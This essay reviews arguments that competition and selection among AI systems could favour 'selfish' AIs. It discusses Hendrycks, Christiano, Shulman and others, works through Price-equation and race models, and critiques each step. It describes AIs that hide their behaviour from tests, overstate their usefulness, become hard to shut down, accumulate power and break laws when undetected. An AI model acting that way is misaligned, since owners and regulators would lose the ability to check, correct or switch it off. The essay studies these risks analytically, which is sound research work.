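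Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, described selection among firms. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), companies hand over their management to AI one function at a time, because those that do so outperform the rest. The automated companies come to trade mainly with each other. By the time people are certain that this "production web" is working against them, it is too well defended and too closely tied to everything else to stop. It gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen. Critch's general point was that some processes lead to the same outcome whoever takes part. If one company refuses to automate, another takes its place. Building AIs that faithfully serve their owners would not prevent the outcome, because the owners are competing with each other.

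Both futures are imagined, and in each, customers, voters and courts would have to miss or ignore many years of warnings. But the two essays established that catastrophe is possible even with many AIs and no dominant one, a possibility that got little attention in Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky.

### Evolutionary futures and the spread of farming

Assadi grouped these fears under the term "evolutionary future", which means a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The result may be good or bad. The definition excludes competition that serves somebody's purpose, such as competition in a market that a government deliberately sets up to lower prices. It also excludes a compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied, since the parties chose it.

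Assadi's main historical example is farmers displacing foragers because they had more people to fight for land. To prevent this, foraging bands would have needed an agreement covering everyone who might take up farming, and Stone Age people had no means of making or enforcing one. Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody decided on it. Exceptions such as the Andaman Islanders fit this explanation, since they kept foraging for thousands of years while farmers had no ships that could reach them, and some of them still do.

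Farming is a limited guide to AI. It harmed people's health and ended their way of life, but early farmers may have wanted much the same things as their foraging ancestors, such as food, children and the respect of their neighbours. The example is good evidence that competition can force people into behaviour they would rather have avoided, but weaker evidence that it changes what they value. Assadi distinguishes these two possibilities. In the first, technology might stop changing, leaving the most competitive practices dominant indefinitely. In the second, competition might change what the competitors want, so that a later generation would choose differently from us even if it were free to choose.

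Recent history seems to count against both. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which probably makes them less competitive, and religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries without any obvious advantage. Assadi thinks this freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary. Technology has changed so fast that no practice has had time to drive out its rivals before conditions changed again, and incomes far above subsistence let people spend on things that don't help them compete. If growth and invention eventually slow down, selection could begin to eliminate less competitive practices. Assadi names three conditions that could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

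The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the loss that such a future might bring. In *AI Governance*, he starts from the familiar case of developers who cut corners on safety to win a race. He extends it to any situation where people must trade something they value for a competitive advantage, and suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, equality and sustainability.

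### Compete first, spend later

All of these warnings assume that competition will eliminate any value that puts its holders at a disadvantage. Carl Shulman challenged this in 2012, in the earliest such argument Assadi knows of. Shulman imagined two civilisations that begin to colonise the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as they can. The Eudaimonians can spread almost exactly as fast as the Locusts if they wait until they arrive at the last galaxies within reach before they start creating those lives.

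Until then their values barely slow them down. A self-replicating probe has to carry an enormous store of navigation data and engineering knowledge anyway, and an instruction to create happy lives at the end might enlarge that store by one part in a billion. Since most of the probe is fuel and machinery, the instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, far less than either side would lose through ordinary bad luck. Even this handicap would be fatal over an endless distance, but the race is finite because the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond a few billion light years out of reach.

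Christiano developed a more general version in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a game theory argument, which shows, for example, that the second player in noughts and crosses has no method that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, because an extra move never does any harm. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

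Christiano supposes that an AI with its own goals controls 1% of the world's resources and that people control the other 99%. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, he divides the people into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. Each of these hundred equal players should end up with about 1% of the influence, so people together should have about 99%. People don't need to be good at the work themselves, provided that they have AIs to do it for them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discussed the argument in a 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?", compares the arrangement to parents hiring a security guard, whose labour serves what the parents care about.

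If this is correct, competition selects for behaviour but not for values. A patient altruist and a pure expansionist act the same way until the competition ends, so it cannot favour one over the other. This applies to good and bad values alike, so the players would keep whatever shares they began with, even if AIs with strange goals began with 99%. Christiano put this forward as an assumption whose failures were worth studying. He thought the most obvious failure was that people might not be able to build AIs that pursue human goals at all.

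### Plans that only some can copy

The fish farmers would all be better off with a binding agreement to run their filters. Carlsmith thinks writers often confuse this problem with a harder one, in which the winner likes the result. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy gets Locusts to the next one 1% faster. A rival who wanted the galaxy for something else must either burn it too or fall behind. Nobody can bargain with the Locusts to stop, because they have no other use for a galaxy. Shulman had partly anticipated this problem. He expected Eudaimonians to burn resources early, when speed wins the most territory, and to stop well before the end, once there was little left to win. How much they would have left depends on facts about space travel that nobody yet knows.

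Carlsmith also lists handicaps that affect more familiar values. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't use a plan that depends on lying or stealing. If the most effective plan causes great suffering, people who care about suffering lose something even when the plan succeeds. Human bodies are fragile, so anyone who wants to protect them has a weakness that other competitors lack. Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others. An agent that never checks whether it is making a mistake may move faster than one that does. A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that people also cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. An AI that always respected its user's short-term wishes might have to pass up such strategies.

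Carlsmith concedes that this test is slightly unfair, because critics can search every possible set of values for the one with the greatest advantage, whereas real rivals may have scruples and weaknesses of their own. Defence might also be easier than attack. One commenter on the talk put the chance of this in space at about 80%, and concluded that letting Locusts do as they pleased would reduce the future's value by perhaps a fifth. The commenter also worried that physics might allow a small group to destroy everything, even if others held 99% of the resources.

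### Patience and drift

Hanson doubts that values escape selection. In "On Evolved Values", a 2021 blog post, he argued that evolution gave our ancestors particular desires that tended to produce descendants in their surroundings, and that with more time, selection should favour creatures that want descendants more directly. Assadi cites the post for the idea that goals can be vestigial and so may disappear, as whales' feet did.

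Competition can still erode the patient altruist's values, even though selection doesn't favor an expansionist over it. A copy that loses the instruction to create happy lives travels just as fast and leaves just as many copies, so over many generations the instruction survives only if something other than selection protects it. Shulman relies on error-correcting codes, which let computers detect and repair faulty copies. Bostrom agrees that such codes could make copying almost perfect, but he expects values to change in other ways, as agents learn, acquire new abilities or combine modules from different minds. Guarding against all these changes takes effort, which a competitor can avoid if it doesn't care what its successors want.

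Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this with settlement over very long distances, which takes few generations and so might lead to different strategies.

Waiting is also difficult. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes and earn the same returns, but one reinvests everything while the other gives away 1% of the fortune each year. The giver has 37% as much as the other after a century, and less than 1% after five centuries. The giver could keep up by saving everything and giving it away at the end, but would have to recognise the end when it came and still want to give. An early respondent to Shulman accepted his reasoning but pointed out that the plan takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different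 problem from finding a person who has it.

### When values survive

Shulman and Christiano are right about competitors that can do whatever their rivals do, can wait, can keep their goals intact, and will eventually be safe enough to stop competing. The last condition is easy to overlook. An agent that starts using its resources for what it cares about while rivals can still attack or outgrow it is like the investor who gives away 1% a year. In Shulman's story, the race ends at the edge of the reachable universe, but the Eudaimonians must still be able to defend the galaxies they have settled. If defense takes all their resources, they will have none left for happy lives.

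The early farmers met few of these conditions. A band that loved foraging could have planted crops to keep its land, intending to go back to foraging once the danger had passed. But the danger would have remained because the neighbours kept farming. Within a few generations, the band would have had too many people to feed by foraging, and the grandchildren would never have learned how to forage.

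Competition among AI companies in the coming years looks more like the farmers' situation than like a race between probes. The people in charge must satisfy investors or voters in the meantime, and nobody knows when, or whether, the rivalry will end. Companies also replace their models often, so a model's values last only if developers deliberately carry them into the next one. And people have to live through the competition, whatever happens afterwards. A company that plans to be generous after winning must still decide what its AI may do this year. If breaking a rule brings in customers and goes unpunished, the company must give up that rule to copy its less scrupulous rivals.

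## Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AIs

Hendrycks's 2023 paper centres on companies in this position. He expects many AIs to spread while they are still improving, and rejects the idea of a lone AI that suddenly takes over. He therefore accepts the economists' first premise, though he allows that power among the AIs might be very unequal.

Hendrycks argues that several AIs are more useful than one, whereas Hanson argued from the history of innovation. Several AIs can work at the same time, and armies, companies and private users want different things from them. A varied group also tends to judge better than a single expert. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 78% of the time.

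However, AIs may not make their mistakes independently. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect many AI agents to run on a few similar models, because few organisations can afford to build the best ones. Such agents would share weaknesses. This weakens the argument from better judgement, but agents built on one model can still have different owners and instructions, which is enough variation for selection to act on. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets, for example, the agents differed only in their prompts.

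Because Hendrycks expected there to be many AIs, he also had a different fear from earlier writers, who had often imagined a flaw in training leaving an AI with a senseless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. He thought such an AI would do badly against rivals that didn't waste their resources on paperclips. He expected dangerous AIs to spread even without a flaw in training, because they are good at what their owners want done.

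### Why selection would act on AIs

Hendrycks then argues that AIs meet Lewontin's three conditions. Variation exists because there are many AIs for many purposes. Retention can happen when developers copy or modify a model, or when AIs learn by imitating other AIs. Even a company that trains a model from scratch reuses designs and data that worked before. Differential fitness holds because people copy, imitate and use some AIs more than others.

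An appendix gives a stricter version of the conditions, based on Godfrey-Smith's work. A trait must vary, the variation must carry over to the next generation, individuals with the trait must tend to leave more (or less) information behind, and the trait must be part of the reason they do. If the best-selling chatbot happened to have a blue logo, blue logos might become more common without the colour having been selected for. These conditions don't refer to genes, and neither does the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes over time, which Hendrycks cites in support.

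Hendrycks concludes that some natural selection among AIs is certain, and that only its intensity is in doubt. Its intensity depends on how fast AIs change, how much they vary and how hard their owners compete, and he expects all three to be high. In his lecture slides on the paper, he presents this certainty as an advantage over other arguments about AI risk, whose proponents have to show that the hazard will arise at all. But every product on the market is under some selection, so the claim he treats as certain is a weak one.

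### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread its own information, often at the expense of others, and altruistic if it helps others spread theirs. Most of his examples are animals. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, takes over an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both and become the fluke's next host. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers readier to mate again. A lion that cared for all cubs equally would leave fewer offspring. Neither animal intends harm, and Hendrycks says that selfish AIs need not intend harm either. Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's 2026 model, AIs become common because their behaviour leads to more copies, whether or not they want to be copied.

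Hendrycks judges selfishness by whether behaviour helps information spread rather than whether it benefits the individual. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder looks altruistic, but her behaviour counts as selfish in this sense because the queen and the other workers carry much of the same information. For the same reason, Hendrycks classes an AI that makes sacrifices for other AIs but not for people as selfish. He also separates selfishness from the wish to survive or hold power, since an agent may spread its information best by giving resources to its successors or dying for them. An AI that let its owner switch it off could therefore still be selfish if shutting down helped its copies spread.

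### From "don't break the law" to "don't get caught"

In the paper's unhappy story, Hendrycks describes how such AIs might come to dominate. Companies give their AIs goals, such as designing a new car or planning a marketing campaign, and add side-constraints, which are rules the AI must follow while pursuing the goal. One company tells its AI not to break the law. A less responsible company tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law, or to risk it only when the fines would be smaller than the profits. The second AI has all the first one's options and a few more. It may seldom use the extra options, but Hendrycks expects it to do better when it does.

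*The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023), an article for TIME magazine, illustrates this part of the argument with a chief executive whose AI assistant starts by drafting emails. At first, people check the AI's work carefully. After months without a mistake, the checks look like a waste of money, and the company drops them. Instructions become vaguer, and the AI gets access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. The executive sees more cautious firms falling behind and hands over more responsibility, until the executive's job is largely nominal. By then the owner knows that the AI gets results but not how, so it could commit crimes without anyone having approved them.

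Whether the looser rule is an advantage depends on how well the law is enforced. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns a company $100,000 and the fine is $500,000. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the average fine per offence is $50,000 and the shortcut is profitable. If they catch one in three, the average is about $167,000 and it isn't. An economist could therefore object that the story assumes weak law enforcement. Catching more offenders on average would reduce the advantage of an AI that can tell which offences will go unnoticed, but it wouldn't remove it, because the AI would commit only those offences. The authorities would have to get better at finding the best-hidden offences.

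Having more options can also be a handicap, because other people respond to what an agent can do. A customer may pay more for an AI that can't cheat. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI that earns trust by binding itself to erase private information, which a person can't reliably do. Selection could then favour the stricter rule, provided customers can verify that the AI follows it. If they can't, an AI that only claims to follow the rule will sell just as well.

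### Traits that spread

Hendrycks speculates that some traits might recur in successful AIs, much as eyes evolved separately in many kinds of animal. The first trait on his list is being useful, which Cowen also expected selection to favour. The second is appearing useful. An AI might persuade its owner that it is doing more good than it is, or leave out important but inconvenient facts.

Testing would remove this trait only if AIs behaved the same way in tests as they do at work. Volkswagen installed software that changed how its cars' engines ran during emissions tests, so the cars could pass without being clean. Hendrycks also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that predatory people usually restrain themselves where they expect punishment. Thousands of generations of punishment have therefore failed to eliminate the tendency. An AI that could recognise a test might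 escape selection in the same way.

Hendrycks also lists self-preservation. A company that wants to save money is more likely to switch off an AI that is easy to switch off than one tied into its daily work, so AIs of the second kind become more common. The AI needn't want to survive, and old payroll software has lasted in many offices for the same reason. Buyers who have been trapped before may look for a product they can easily leave, but that protects them only at the time of purchase. The last trait Hendrycks lists is seeking power, since an AI with more money and influence can do more for its owner, which makes it more attractive to adopt.

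Hendrycks goes further when he discusses AIs that can rewrite their own code. Such an AI could change its values, and he expects the winners to be those that come to value their own spread above everything else. He calls this "fitness convergence". It is the strongest claim in the paper and probably the least secure. Shulman's patient Eudaimonians are a counterexample, at least where the competition will end, and Hendrycks doesn't discuss that possibility.

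### Generations lasting minutes

Biological evolution is slow because generations are long. Hendrycks points out that an AI can copy its code and edit the copy as easily as any other program, perhaps hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so millions or billions of AI generations might pass within a human lifetime. He expects the AIs with the fewest restrictions to improve fastest and to drift furthest from what their designers intended. He thinks people's original intentions will soon be irrelevant once AIs are designing AIs.

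A thousand edits amount to a thousand rounds of selection only if something tries out each version, copies the better ones and discards the rest. Customers and courts need months or years to do this. Automated tests or other AIs could do it in minutes, but the result would then depend on what the tests measured or what those AIs selected for. Very fast evolution is therefore most plausible where people have already stopped selecting, which means it would be the result of losing control and can't explain how people lost it.

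Rapid change also makes it less certain that traits will be retained from one generation to the next. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) starts from Hendrycks's concern but notes that an advanced AI might design descendants that have little in common with it after a single generation. If a deceptive AI designs its successor from scratch, the successor may not be deceptive. Hendrycks answers that rapid change only means more generations in less time, each resembling the one before, which is true of small edits but not of a complete redesign.

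Hendrycks also compares AIs with people. Computer chips switch about a million to a billion times faster than human neurons. At the lower figure, an AI in a negotiation would have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second that passed. AIs can also read everything written on a subject, copy themselves exactly and maintain millions of working relationships, while people manage one or two hundred. Hendrycks concludes that AIs will be fitter than people in every respect, and he treats automation as a sign that selection already favours them.

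Automation is a different measure from biological fitness. When a company replaces a clerk with an AI, the AI gains a job, but the clerk doesn't necessarily have fewer children. The population would begin to fall only if people who lost their work also lost their means of living. Hanson thought this a real danger for people without savings or insurance. Hendrycks's comparison shows that AIs could take over most of what people do, but he needs a further argument about income and property to show that people would die out.

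### The premises and the conclusion

Hendrycks states his main argument in two premises:

- Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition and the selfish behaviour of AIs weaken the measures people take for safety.
- Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and AI development is not one of the exceptional situations in which it produces altruism.

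Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. His premises support each other, since selfish AIs would take control away from people, leaving natural selection less constrained.

If Hendrycks is right, one developer making a safe AI does not solve the problem, because other developers will build less altruistic AIs that win customers and spread. In the foom scenario, the outcome depends on whether the leading team gets its design right, whereas in Hendrycks's scenario that team can get it right and still lose its market to a less scrupulous competitor. By the same reasoning, it is not enough for each AI to obey its owner, since the owners are rivals and some of them will ask for harmful things.

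Hendrycks's main evidence for the first premise is the history of AI, in which developers accepted less transparency at each step in return for better performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined 200 million moves a second according to rules that people could read. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and could also master Go, but nobody could simply read off why it chose a move. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers hadn't planned or predicted, including explaining how to make bombs. He notes that researchers used to talk about "designing" AIs and now talk about "steering" them.

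This history shows that developers will give up a safety property when it gets in the way of ability, but not that any of these systems spread by being selfish. People chose AlphaZero's methods because they worked, and the loss of transparency was a side effect. Hendrycks would not accept a contrast between people's choices and natural selection. In his view, a developer who picks an AI because it is more competitive is carrying out selection driven by competition, so nearly all commercial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. That makes his first premise much easier to defend but also a weaker claim, and Boudry and Friederich accuse him of relying on two meanings of "natural selection".

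To support the second premise, he argues that what sustains kindness among animals, such as shared genes and returned favours, would encourage AIs to help each other and leave people out. He qualifies both premises with "may" and "tends to", and the paper gives no basis for calculating the 80% probability of doom that Cowen questioned.

### How the argument changed in later versions

Later in 2023, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside repeated both premises almost unchanged in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. The premises appear in a chapter on the AI race between companies and between armies, so selection is presented as the long-run result of rivalry among people. To show how fast AIs might displace people, they imagined a new human species that doesn't die of old age, thinks 30% faster every year and can produce adult offspring for a few thousand dollars each. After ten years, its members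 would think almost fourteen times as fast as at the start.

One new example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Companies keep and refine the algorithms that hold users' attention and drop the others, which the overview calls survival of the most addictive. This is better evidence than flukes and lions because it involves real software under commercial selection. It also fits the results of Pilgrim and colleagues, whose agents evolved towards whatever earned money. Most social media companies earn money from advertisers, who pay for attention. A business whose users paid for good advice might select for something else. Researchers also still disagree about how much harm the algorithms do.

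Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that people have only "nominal influence" over which AIs succeed. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, but in 2019 it began allowing investors a limited profit because it needed money to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which later decided that it had to sell products too. Competition changed what both companies did, even though they had staff who cared about safety. This is evidence about selection among firms, but it doesn't show whether their AIs became more deceptive.

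The overview comes close to answering Cowen. It accepts that people would at first select cooperative AIs, but predicts that this would stop once AIs ran most processes and dealt mainly with each other. Hendrycks and Cowen therefore agree about the early period but disagree about whether people will still be selecting AIs later.

Hammond and colleagues gave a more cautious account in 2025. They cite Hendrycks for the idea that competition could select for aggression or dishonesty, but they tie it to particular conditions, such as developers keeping the AIs that do best relative to others, so that one agent's loss is another's gain. They regard training as the most important selection pressure on today's leading systems, though they say replacement by users and developers after release "could become more relevant in future". Hendrycks's argument depends on both selection and competition, which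 Hammond and colleagues treat as separate because agents can compete without changing.

An experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) bears on Hendrycks's second premise. They had copies of a language model play a repeated game in which each player could gain by being less cooperative, and let later generations inherit the strategies of the successful players. They ran the experiment separately with models from three families. Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60%. The same selection had different effects on different models, which suggests that what developers put into a model matters. But the agents were cooperating with each other, which Hendrycks expects AIs to do. The experiment doesn't show how they would treat people who had nothing to offer them.

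Hendrycks has not softened his forecast. *Evolutionary Pressures*, part of his 2024 textbook, the AI Safety Book, says to expect "selfish" AIs by default, optimised for their own reproduction rather than human wellbeing. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) warns that some utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. He raised the same worry in 2023, when he criticised technologists who regard AIs as humanity's rightful heirs. This danger is separate from selection, which could displace people even if everyone at the companies wanted to prevent it.

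### Which economists Hendrycks used

The 2023 paper does not cite Hanson, Alchian or Friedman, but it does cite other economists. Hendrycks cites Geoffrey Hodgson and Richard Nelson to show that scholars have applied Darwinian ideas outside biology. He uses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation to argue that well-behaved AIs could still produce a bad result together. In that model, people who each want only some neighbours like themselves end up living in separate districts. Hendrycks also cites John Harsanyi in a passage on moral philosophy.

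So Hendrycks seems to have forecast many competing AIs independently of Hanson, and his different reasons for the forecast also suggest this. A reference list can't prove it, since Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky was well known among AI safety researchers. Nelson is also an indirect connection, because he helped develop an evolutionary theory of the firm that draws substantially on Alchian. Still, the agreement about the number of AIs is stronger evidence if neither side took the idea from the other.

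The paper hardly addresses the economists' other premises. It has little on how contracts or liability might restrain AIs, which is roughly what Cowen complained about. In one of the lecture slides, Hendrycks considers commerce as a reason for AIs to cooperate with people, but dismisses it, arguing that AIs will gain less from trading with people as they become more advanced. The slides don't address economists' standard reply that trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything.

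### When automating a job counts as selfish

Hendrycks's examples of selfish AIs range from the sinister to the ordinary. They include an AI that pretends to be good until it is powerful enough to do as it likes, one that wins affection by imitating a dead relative, and one that helps researchers build better but less understandable AIs. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless is also behaving selfishly, even if it doesn't know what a human being is.

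The last example doesn't fit Hendrycks's own definition well. In the appendix, he says that selfishness and altruism concern the spread of information, not wellbeing, and losing a job reduces a person's wellbeing without necessarily reducing the spread of any information the person carries. In the overview, he uses a looser definition, under which selfish traits are those that expand the influence of AIs at people's expense. Automation fits that better, but by the same standard the steam drills that replaced railway workers and the spreadsheets that replaced bookkeepers were selfish too. Hendrycks accepts that many evolving things, such as car designs, are harmless because they can't act for themselves. If so, AIs are dangerous because they can act for themselves, and calling them selfish adds little.

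Suppose two hospitals buy the same AI to watch over patients at night. One has been short of nurses for years and dismisses nobody, while the other dismisses ten staff. The AI does the same work in both, yet by Hendrycks's examples it is selfish only in the second. "Selfish" here describes what the hospital did with its staff, not how the AI will behave towards anyone.

Some of the disagreement over selfish AIs comes from Hendrycks's broad definition of "selfish". According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), people select AIs for usefulness, which makes them submissive and flattering, the opposite of selfish. It also warns that flattery can reinforce people's unhealthy beliefs and make them more extreme. Hendrycks would call an AI selfish if it spread by flattering people in ways that harm them. Both accounts describe the same chatbot, and their only substantive disagreement is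 about whether such an AI would ever try to take control.

The wide definition is useful because it covers harm done without malice. Gorillas, for example, are in danger because people need the same land, although hardly anyone wants to hurt them. But the definition doesn't support Hendrycks's claim, in his introduction, that selfish AIs will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. The hospital's AI might be devoted to its patients and still put nurses out of work. Layoffs are evidence that AIs can displace people, but a prediction that AIs will deceive their owners or resist shutdown needs separate evidence.

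## The arithmetic of selection: what the equations settle and what they leave open

Hendrycks claims that AIs told not to get caught breaking the law will generally outperform AIs told never to break it. This leaves open how fast the looser rule would spread and how much law enforcement it would take to stop it. Cowen had such gaps in mind when he asked on Marginal Revolution for a model instead of verbal arguments. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, is one way to work out the answers.

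### The Price equation

George Price introduced the equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes, but it applies to any population whose members leave copies or successors:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is how much of a trait an individual has, *z̄* is the population average, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that average from one cycle to the next. An individual's fitness, *w*, is the number of copies it leaves in the next cycle (counting itself, if it is still there), and *w̄* is the average fitness. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies, and E means the average over the present population.

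The covariance term is the selection term. The other is the transmission term, which covers everything that alters a trait between one version and the next. For AIs, that includes retraining, rewritten prompts and copying errors. Both terms are divided by average fitness because only how much each AI spreads relative to the others matters. If every AI doubles in number, their proportions stay the same.

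### Lax AIs among strict ones

Suppose 1% of the AIs working for companies are lax, meaning that they will break the law if they expect to get away with it, and the rest are strict. In each cycle, companies decide which AIs to keep, copy or replace. A strict AI leaves one copy on average and a lax one leaves 1.1, so the number of lax AIs grows 10% per cycle while the number of strict ones stays constant. Let *z* be 1 for lax AIs and 0 for strict ones, so that *z̄* is the share of AIs that are lax. Assume for now that each copy has the same *z* as its original, which makes the transmission term zero.

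The covariance is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.00099, and average fitness is 1.001. Dividing the covariance by average fitness gives a rise of about 0.1 percentage points, so lax AIs make up 1.1% of the population after one cycle. The ratio of lax to strict AIs starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 10% every cycle. The lax share is about 9% after 24 cycles, about half after 48, and about 91% after 72.

The size of the advantage matters far more than how rare the lax AIs are at the start. If only one AI in ten thousand were lax, they would need about 97 cycles to reach half the population, roughly twice as long as before. With the original starting share but an advantage of 1% instead of 10%, they would need 462. Learning that carelessness brings little advantage would therefore be much more reassuring than knowing that few companies are careless today.

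The equation also measures time in cycles, not years. If companies reconsider their AIs once a year, 48 cycles take 48 years, and legislators have plenty of time to notice. If they do it weekly, the same change takes eleven months.

### Penalties and retraining

Suppose that inspectors sometimes catch a lax AI, and that it then leaves 0.6 copies instead of 1.1, perhaps because its owner has to pay a fine and cut back. If inspectors catch a fraction *q* of lax AIs in each cycle, the average lax AI leaves 1.1 − 0.5*q* copies. When *q* is 20%, this equals 1, the same as a strict AI, so lax AIs have no advantage. At 10%, lax AIs still reach half the population, but it takes them 94 cycles. At 30%, the ratio of lax to strict AIs falls by 5% a cycle. If the reduction in copies were half as large, inspectors would have to catch 40% of lax AIs to remove the advantage.

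This assumes that inspectors catch lax AIs one by one. If all the lax AIs run on the same model, a single investigation might expose every one of them. Suppose this happens in one cycle out of five. Over five cycles, their number is multiplied by 1.1 four times and by 0.6 once, which leaves 12% fewer than before, although the catch rate is still 20%. The break-even rate is now about 16%. A population of identical AIs is therefore somewhat easier to deter than a varied one, provided the investigations happen.

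Retraining works through the transmission term. A hundred lax AIs leave 110 copies, so if engineers turn ten of those copies into strict AIs, the lax ones no longer gain on their rivals. That is about 9% of the copies, and retraining a larger share in every cycle stops the spread. Retraining a smaller share slows the spread and limits how far it goes. At 5%, lax AIs level off at 45% of the population, because their edge over the average AI shrinks as they become common, while retraining still converts 5% of their copies each cycle. For any of this to work, engineers have to be able to tell which copies are lax.

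Owners can also loosen their AIs' rules between versions. If they did this for 1% of strict AIs in each cycle, it would at first add about ten times as much to the lax share as selection does. A trend toward looser rules could therefore do more harm early on than competition between AIs.

The equation can show how fast a trait spreads, but it doesn't supply any of these numbers. Whether a lax AI gains 10% or loses 5% depends on courts, inspectors, customers and engineers. If customers paid extra for AIs that verifiably kept the law, and this gave strict AIs a 10% advantage, they would go from 1% of the market to half of it in 48 cycles.

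The Price equation holds for any population because it only divides a change that has already happened into two parts. A positive covariance between a trait and success therefore doesn't show that the trait caused the success. In the earlier example of a best-selling chatbot with a blue logo, the equation would show as much selection for the logo as for whatever made the chatbot sell. Showing that lax AIs spread because they are lax would require comparing AIs that differ only in how lax they are.

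### Races between developers

The largest body of formal work related to Cowen's request uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more spread because others imitate them. The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues built a basic model of this kind in *To regulate or not* (2019). Teams race through rounds of development to dominate some field of AI. A careful team pays for safety work, which also slows it down, while a careless team saves the money and moves faster but runs a risk. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) restates the model with a race of uncertain length. If the chance that another round will be needed is ω, the average race lasts 1/(1 − ω) rounds, or ten rounds when ω is 90%.

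A simplified version with two teams, which ignores the cost of safety work, shows how the dilemma arises. Careless teams are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. Winning is worth 100 to a careful team and 150 to a careless one, because the careless team finishes sooner. Half of all careless teams have an accident and lose everything. Two careful teams can expect 50 each. A careless team racing a careful one can expect 75, and its rival gets nothing. Two careless teams can expect 37.5 each. Each team can therefore expect more by being careless, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both were careful than if both were careless.

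The result depends on the risk of an accident. If the risk is below a third, two careless teams earn more than two careful ones, so carelessness is worth the risk if only the teams' own earnings count. If it is above about 78%, careful teams earn more on average when the two kinds are equally common, and imitation tends to favour them. Between those values, selection tends to spread carelessness even though the teams would earn more if they were all careful.

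Han argued in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) that regulation is needed in this middle range. Punishing all unsafe development reduces it there, but also suppresses useful innovation where the risk is low. Punishing only developers who have voluntarily committed to safety for unsafe work mostly avoids suppressing that innovation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends the model to networks of companies with unequal influence. In a short race, whether a dilemma arises depends on the risk of an accident, while in a long race it depends on the chance that monitoring exposes unsafe work.

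These models support part of each side's argument. Competition can spread unsafe behaviour that the competitors themselves would rather avoid, as Hendrycks expects, and well-aimed penalties can prevent it, as Hanson expects. But the basic model assumes that an accident harms only the team that causes it. If one team's accident could ruin everyone, a careful team would gain much less from its caution, because a rival's accident could still ruin it. The models also describe selection among developers, and the AIs in them have no traits of their own.

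*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, notes that existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all race, although several advanced AIs might coexist. It adds that they neglect the social setting, including how users' expectations influence the way developers design their AIs. Cowen would also complain that this leaves out both the economists' expectation of many AIs and his own point that people will copy the ones that please them.

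### Copies that share their luck

A newer model comes much closer to what Cowen asked for. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an AI agent that must sometimes choose between completing its task and obeying a rule of conduct. Each copy of the agent that makes the choice its environment happens to reward produces a fixed number of new copies, and the others produce none. All copies face the same circumstances at the same time.

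Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%. A single copy does best by always finishing the task. But if every copy does so, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards obedience, and its chance of lasting even 20 generations is about 1%. In the long run, a lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% obey the rule. Like a diversified portfolio, this split gives up some average return for protection against ruin, since a copy succeeds 68% of the time instead of 80%. If each successful copy leaves two, the lineage grows by about 21% per generation, whereas one that splits its copies evenly doesn't grow at all.

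Brennan and colleagues prove for their model in general that the fastest-growing lineage takes each action as often as the environment rewards it. Selection therefore favours AIs that never break a rule where people never reward breaking it, and AIs that break it one time in a hundred where breaking it is rewarded that often. Cowen's pleasing AIs and Hendrycks's selfish ones would each prosper in an environment that rewarded them, so neither is the natural result of selection in this model.

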